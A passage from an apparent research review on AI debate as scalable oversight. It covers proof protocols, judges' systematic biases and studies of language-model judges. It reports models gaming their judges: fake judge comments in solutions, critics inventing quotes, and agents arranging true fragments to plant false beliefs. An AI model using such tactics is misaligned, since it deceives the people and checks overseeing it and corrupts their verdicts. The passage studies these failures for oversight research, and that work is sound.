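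4. The system draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would be true in that case. This determines the reward for the round.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process starts again from step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

In each round, Alice receives

weight × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

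and Bob receives the negative of that amount. The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The direction is +1 if Alice said that Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. The weight grows from round to round, so an honest Alice who loses a little to Bob's early lies can win back more later. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

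The warehouse example shows why this helps. Alice claims that all 40 circuits were sound and splits them into four groups of ten. Bob gives her claim a probability of zero. He doesn't know which group contains the fault, so he says exactly one group does and each is equally likely. Every combination drawn from his probabilities includes a faulty group, so his answers are consistent and Alice gains nothing by challenging the zero probability.

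She then picks a group, which Bob has said is sound with probability 3/4. Suppose she says that this is too low and a judge can check the whole group. Three times in four the group is sound and she gains 1/4. One time in four it contains the fault and she loses 3/4. Her average gain, before weighting, is

3/4 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 0

If Alice can't locate the fault any better than Bob can, she can't gain by hiding it. The proof that Bob can do this in general relies on a method that adjusts his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the truth, on average over many questions. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but not vastly more if each split has few subclaims. In the published bound, each extra subclaim in a split multiplies the computation he needs by about eight.

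This protection against a dishonest Alice holds however she splits the claim. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win also requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't create a large doubt about the whole. The number ρ sets how stable the argument must be. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing.

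Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose two-thirds of the studies do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, in the worst case the errors would always reverse the majority, so ρ is 4.

An account that needs all ten of its parts is much less stable. If each part has a 5% chance of being false, and no two parts can be false together, the whole account has a 50% chance of being false. Its ρ is therefore 10, the highest value possible with ten parts. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of splitting. With d at 3, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. Unless ρ is well below the number of parts, the method saves little effort compared with writing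 out the full argument.

The protocol deals well with a false account made of many plausible parts, because Bob can cast modest doubt on each part without finding the lie, but it deals less well with a true account that has the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are fragile. An honest debater would do better to offer several separate reasons for thinking the fire was an accident, any one of which could fail without defeating the case, than a single sequence that depends on a worn cable, a tripped breaker and a stack of damp cardboard.

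Brown-Cohen and colleagues issued a corrected version in July 2026 because an error in their first definition of stability affected the main theorem. Their theorem guarantees only that Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, and that reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a later protocol in which each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. This holds on every individual question, not just on average. If a claim is false, Bob can efficiently point the judge to a flawed subclaim.

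Both protocols end with a judge answering a small question, but splitting a claim doesn't guarantee that the small questions are easy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that experts will still disagree about some parts of a hard research question, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. In the warehouse case, "Did the log record a shutdown?" is easier than the original question, but "Would a man in Reyes's position do this?" may be no easier, and it is the question on which a good story sways the judge most.

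### Judges who make predictable errors

A judge who is nearly always right about small questions may still be unreliable in a debate, because the debaters influence which question the judge has to answer. Suppose a judge would get 2% of possible final questions wrong. The judge would be wrong 2% of the time if the final question were chosen at random, but every time if a debater could always steer the debate to a question the judge gets wrong.

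In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched an analysis in which debate is open to exploitation when the judge's errors are systematic. Debaters can then steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots. A tendency to overrate accounts that include a fitting motive would be such a blind spot. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

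Voudouris proposed juries as a partial remedy. They help when the jurors' errors are fairly unrelated, but can make matters worse when the jurors share a bias. If 11 jurors vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If a misleading story lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

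Another approach is to require arguments that hold up even if some of the judge's answers are wrong. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which. It then considers a debate where Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may change some of the judge's answers, so Alice would have to build an argument that works despite those changes. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) similarly describes a robust computation, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong.

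An account that depends on every one of its details fails this test, because a single changed answer can defeat it. Evidence from several independent records does better. But the assumption about the judge is hard to verify for debates. Even if researchers measured a 2% error rate on ordinary questions, a trained debater might find kinds of questions that they hadn't tested.

### True details chosen to mislead

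A debater can mislead without stating anything false. It might say that Reyes had quarrelled with his manager, had a key and had once been late with a fire inspection, but leave out that he was in hospital that night. Each detail is true, so the opponent can't refute any of them. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their debates and let debaters also argue about which answer the claims made so far really support.

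The opponent can also supply what the speaker left out. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) reviews research showing that selected true reports can distort people's beliefs if they don't correct for the selection. It also describes a model in which two litigants produce costly evidence for a jury that wrongly treats the selected evidence as a random sample. When both sides produce evidence, the jury in this model reaches the decision it would have made with full information. An opponent who knows about the hospital can protect even a naive judge by mentioning it.

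That protection is weaker when the misleading impression doesn't affect the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so deserves to win. But many different sets of true evidence would show this, and the debater can choose one that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about who is to blame, which the debate never examined. The opponent's reward depends only on whether the bridge is unsafe, so it has no reason to object.

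Holland and colleagues studied this in a mathematical version of debate with cross-examination, where the debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation. The rules tolerate small inaccuracies, and the debater uses that tolerance to shift every report slightly up or down according to some hidden fact. The information that the transcript reveals about the fact grows at least in proportion to

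(size of the shift)² × number of steps

until it reaches a limit. The debater's chance of winning barely changes as long as each shift is small enough. In their theorem, small enough means less than about 0.0004 at most, so by this formula the debater would need millions of steps to convey much. The result shows that a correct verdict and accurate individual reports don't prevent this kind of influence. It doesn't measure how much a debater could achieve by choosing which true facts to mention in an ordinary conversation, where there is far more freedom than in the fourth decimal place of a probability.

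Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge a run of reports for leaning in one direction, as well as a single report for being inaccurate. The judge can detect a smaller lean in a longer run, but detecting one a tenth as large takes a run a hundred times as long. With this rule, a debater who reports honestly still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while one whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The check works on numbers that the judge can compare with a correct value, and nobody has a correct value for how much a true account of the warehouse fire should include about Daniel Reyes.

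## Language models as judges of detailed accounts

Training by debate needs more verdicts than people can supply, so developers may use a weaker language model as the judge. Good stories could sway this model as they sway people, because it learned from human writing. But that writing also includes decades of articles about the Linda problem, so a model may choose the correct answer, "bank teller", only because it was in the training data.

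### The conjunction fallacy in language models

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev 1.13.0 between 30 September and 5 October 2026. Jev reads a written question and returns a probability for each possible answer instead of generating text. In one task, it had to choose which was more probable, that a person held a certain job or that the person held that job and belonged to an activist group. Jev answered correctly all 500 times with the original wording, but incorrectly all 500 times after the researchers edited the task while keeping its logical structure.

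Jev was also more confident when it was wrong. With two options, its confidence is twice the probability of the chosen option, minus one. Its confidence averaged 94% to 95% on the edited task, depending on the order of the options, and works out at 73% to 87% on the original. A developer who sent only low-confidence verdicts to a person for review would have missed these errors.

Asking Jev the same question 500 times shows how consistently it answers that question, but little about how it answers others. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios, varying the subject, wording, language and plausibility of the added event. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of 15,000 responses, slightly worse than chance. It was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine. It was right 40% of the time when the conjunction came first and 52% when it came second. In two scenarios,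 it was always right with one order and always wrong with the other.

The results of the first two tasks could differ because Jev had memorized the original problem, or because it was sensitive to some feature of the wording that the edit changed. Imperatrice and colleagues don't claim to have shown memorization.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested for memorization more directly. They slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles to make each one easy. In the original version of one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because the purple and yellow ones can meet in pairs and all turn maroon.

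Models that solved the famous puzzles often failed the easy ones, reusing steps from the harder solution. The researchers then kept the logic of the easy puzzles but changed the setting, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans. Every model did better, so the familiar wording had caused at least some of the failures. The models included GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier.

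The same method would work for the Linda problem. The options could be "a bank teller who is not a feminist" and "a bank teller who is a feminist". Neither option includes the other, so a model that had only learned to pick the less detailed statement would have no valid reason for its choice. Malek and colleagues also cite Jiang and colleagues (2024), who changed the names in conjunction problems and added celebrities or irrelevant material. They found signs that models were responding to particular words instead of the logic.

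Other tests of model reasoning give little help with the conjunction fallacy in current models:

- Imperatrice and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Suri and colleagues that found conjunction errors in GPT-3.5, a much older model.
- Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten of their questions about beliefs rationally, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro managed two. The questions came from published psychology experiments, so memory may have helped.
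- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024. Their judgment tasks covered anchoring, base rates, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo, but not conjunctions.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, on 383 newly generated logic problems, so that the models could rely less on memorized answers. Models that users rated higher were not correct more often, but a larger share of their mistakes matched the fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. This suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily make fewer human-like errors, though the problems tested deductive logic and so don't show how often the models would break the conjunction rule.

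Warning a model about its biases may not help. Huang and colleagues found that such warnings lowered accuracy on their judgment tasks by about four percentage points. But Bini and colleagues had modest success telling models to think like a rational investor.

### Reasoning, length and confident wording

In most debates, neither answer is a more specific version of the other, so a judge can favour a detailed account without committing the conjunction fallacy. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tests the pull of detail more directly by asking models to judge the same answers with and without the reasoning that led to them.

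The model Qwen3-8B produced the answers, and about 23% of them were right on one dataset. Going by the published rates, each judge accepted the following shares of answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers: without reasoning | Wrong answers: with reasoning | Right answers: without reasoning | Right answers: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 84% | 94% |
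| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 80% | 95% | 94% |

The reasoning made the two smaller judges accept far more wrong answers. Qwen3-8B was 1.7 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one without the reasoning, but only 1.1 times as likely with it, so its approval became almost no evidence that an answer was right. The largest judge changed less, but it already accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers without the reasoning.

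On another dataset, where 94% of the answers were right, the reasoning seemed to help. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75% to 95%, mainly because it now accepted 99% of all answers. GPT-4o's verdicts barely changed. Accepting nearly everything works well when most answers are right, but in a debate between two opposing answers, one is always wrong.

A chain of reasoning adds length, detail and sometimes real evidence together, so this experiment can't show which of them swayed the judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, provides evidence about length alone. When they trained a critic without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. They attributed this to the judge's bias towards long answers. Models trained without a critic also adopted authoritative language, but the researchers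 didn't test whether that language alone swayed the judge.

An irrelevant number can also affect a verdict. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a shoplifting case and mentioned the sum of two dice. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months when the sum was 3 and 6.55 months when it was 9. In the experiment with legal professionals that inspired the test, the averages were 5.28 and 7.81 months, a shift about eight times as large.

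None of these experiments added a hedge or an invented reference while keeping the answer the same. People tend to trust hedged answers less, but these results don't show whether model judges do too.

An argument can also seem better supported without being more persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their positions on subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They kept 145 questions on which every model gave a consistent answer and had the models debate both sides. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, all four models were more persuasive when defending their own positions.

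The researchers then gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments written by the same model, one for that model's position and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's position as clearer and more relevant. Models also tended to cite more evidence and examples in those arguments. Carro and colleagues suggested that defending a view you don't hold may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, though they doubted how far the comparison applies to AI.

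The two results came from different judges, one reading whole debates and the other comparing single arguments. Haiku may also have shared the debaters' opinions. In repeated debates on the same question where both sides argued at once, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, no matter which debater defended it. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether more elaborate arguments lead judges to false conclusions.

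### False conclusions from true fragments

A selection of true facts can mislead language models as well as people. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes an attack in which AI agents together select and arrange true fragments to suggest something false. The agents that read the fragments were highly susceptible to the suggestion, and the resulting false beliefs affected their later decisions. The paper compares this to the Kuleshov effect in film, where viewers read different emotions into the same face depending on the shots around it.

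The reader infers the missing connections between facts, as mock jurors did when they explained their verdicts with events that no witness had mentioned. A judge who learned only that Daniel Reyes had a key and had quarrelled with his manager might likewise suspect him of setting the fire. *Lying with Truths* argues that stronger reasoning can make a model more vulnerable to this error, because the model does more to connect unrelated fragments.

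A later study of the same attack, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), separates three questions: whether each fragment is true, whether the fragments together support the conclusion, and whether the model accepts that conclusion. The tests include true events as well as false rumours. This matters because a model that rejected every conclusion would resist all the rumours but be useless as a judge.

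The study also uses a monitor that treats a conclusion as grounded only if a single accurate post makes it certain. This rule would block a false story built from scattered facts, but it would also reject true conclusions that depend on several records. For example, if the debris shows that the fire began at a cable and a separate log shows that the cable's breaker had failed, neither record alone proves an electrical fault.

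### Debates with model judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared judges' answers before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

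Each debater also had to keep a consistent view of the wider topic. For example, a debater defending a false claim about American policy in the 1970s had to argue as if supersonic airliners had never existed. The judges therefore chose between two coherent accounts, one of them false.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
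| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Here p is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. By the usual threshold of .05, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. GPT-5.2 made more than a third fewer errors after the debates. Human judges in the same study improved from 41% to 58%, but they had far more wrong answers to correct than most of the models did.

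In consultancy, where one AI argued for an answer without an opponent, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 84.4% to 76.6%, a statistically significant drop. The arguments seem to have made this judge less accurate in both settings, and adding an opponent did not clearly prevent this.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the wider topic. The same debates could strengthen that belief in one model and weaken it in another. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before debate to 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

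Panels of judges did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts after each debate. A judge that was alone in being right switched to the wrong answer 26% of the time, while a judge that was alone in being wrong switched to the right answer 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the lone wrong judge was the one that switched more often, but the evidence for this was strong only in panels of seven. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any method. This fits the earlier calculation for juries, where extra jurors don't help if they share a bias.

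How a judge responds to an objection may explain some of these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognized right and wrong answers, weighting the two equally.

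Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings under the main instructions, and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken, summarizing the critic's objection as if it were a witness's testimony. Because both differences appeared in the same pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

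A judge can check an objection to a computer program by working through an example in which the program would fail, but no similar check would show whether Reyes resented his dismissal. Judges that do well on code could therefore still treat a story about a person's motives as evidence.

### What debaters learn in training

Neither Carro and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained their debaters to win. Such training could make debaters more honest or teach them how to fool the judge.

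Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. In one version, the model wrote solutions and earned a reward whenever the judge accepted them. It soon learned to win approval without solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. The judge accepted more solutions even as their accuracy fell.

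In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, a role rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The judge remained much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy was small, but the stability matters more in practice because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

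The critic learned to invent details, among other tactics. With the standard judge, it mostly pointed out missing steps or quibbled over the problem's wording. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic "routinely fabricates direct quotes" from the solution or falsely claims that the solver misread the question.

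The critic easily swayed the judge, even though the judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level the standard judge had achieved without a reply. But the solver also learned to write in capital letters and accuse its opponent, so some of its persuasion still came from tactics unrelated to mathematics.

Telling the critic to be honest did not prevent this behaviour. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but after training it rarely did so, because it earned more reward by attacking them. The same pressure could also favour honesty, as when solvers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly instead because that was an easier way to win. An instruction not to make up facts may therefore have little effect on a trained debater if invented facts win debates.

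Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50 to 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose some restriction of this kind. However, such limits may leave an honest critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to train debaters on mathematics problems, with less encouraging results. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, so it is unclear which difference produced the opposite results.

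Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. When they rewarded it for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its votes were too erratic to learn from. An honest debater with the right answer can therefore still struggle to learn how to persuade a weak judge of it.
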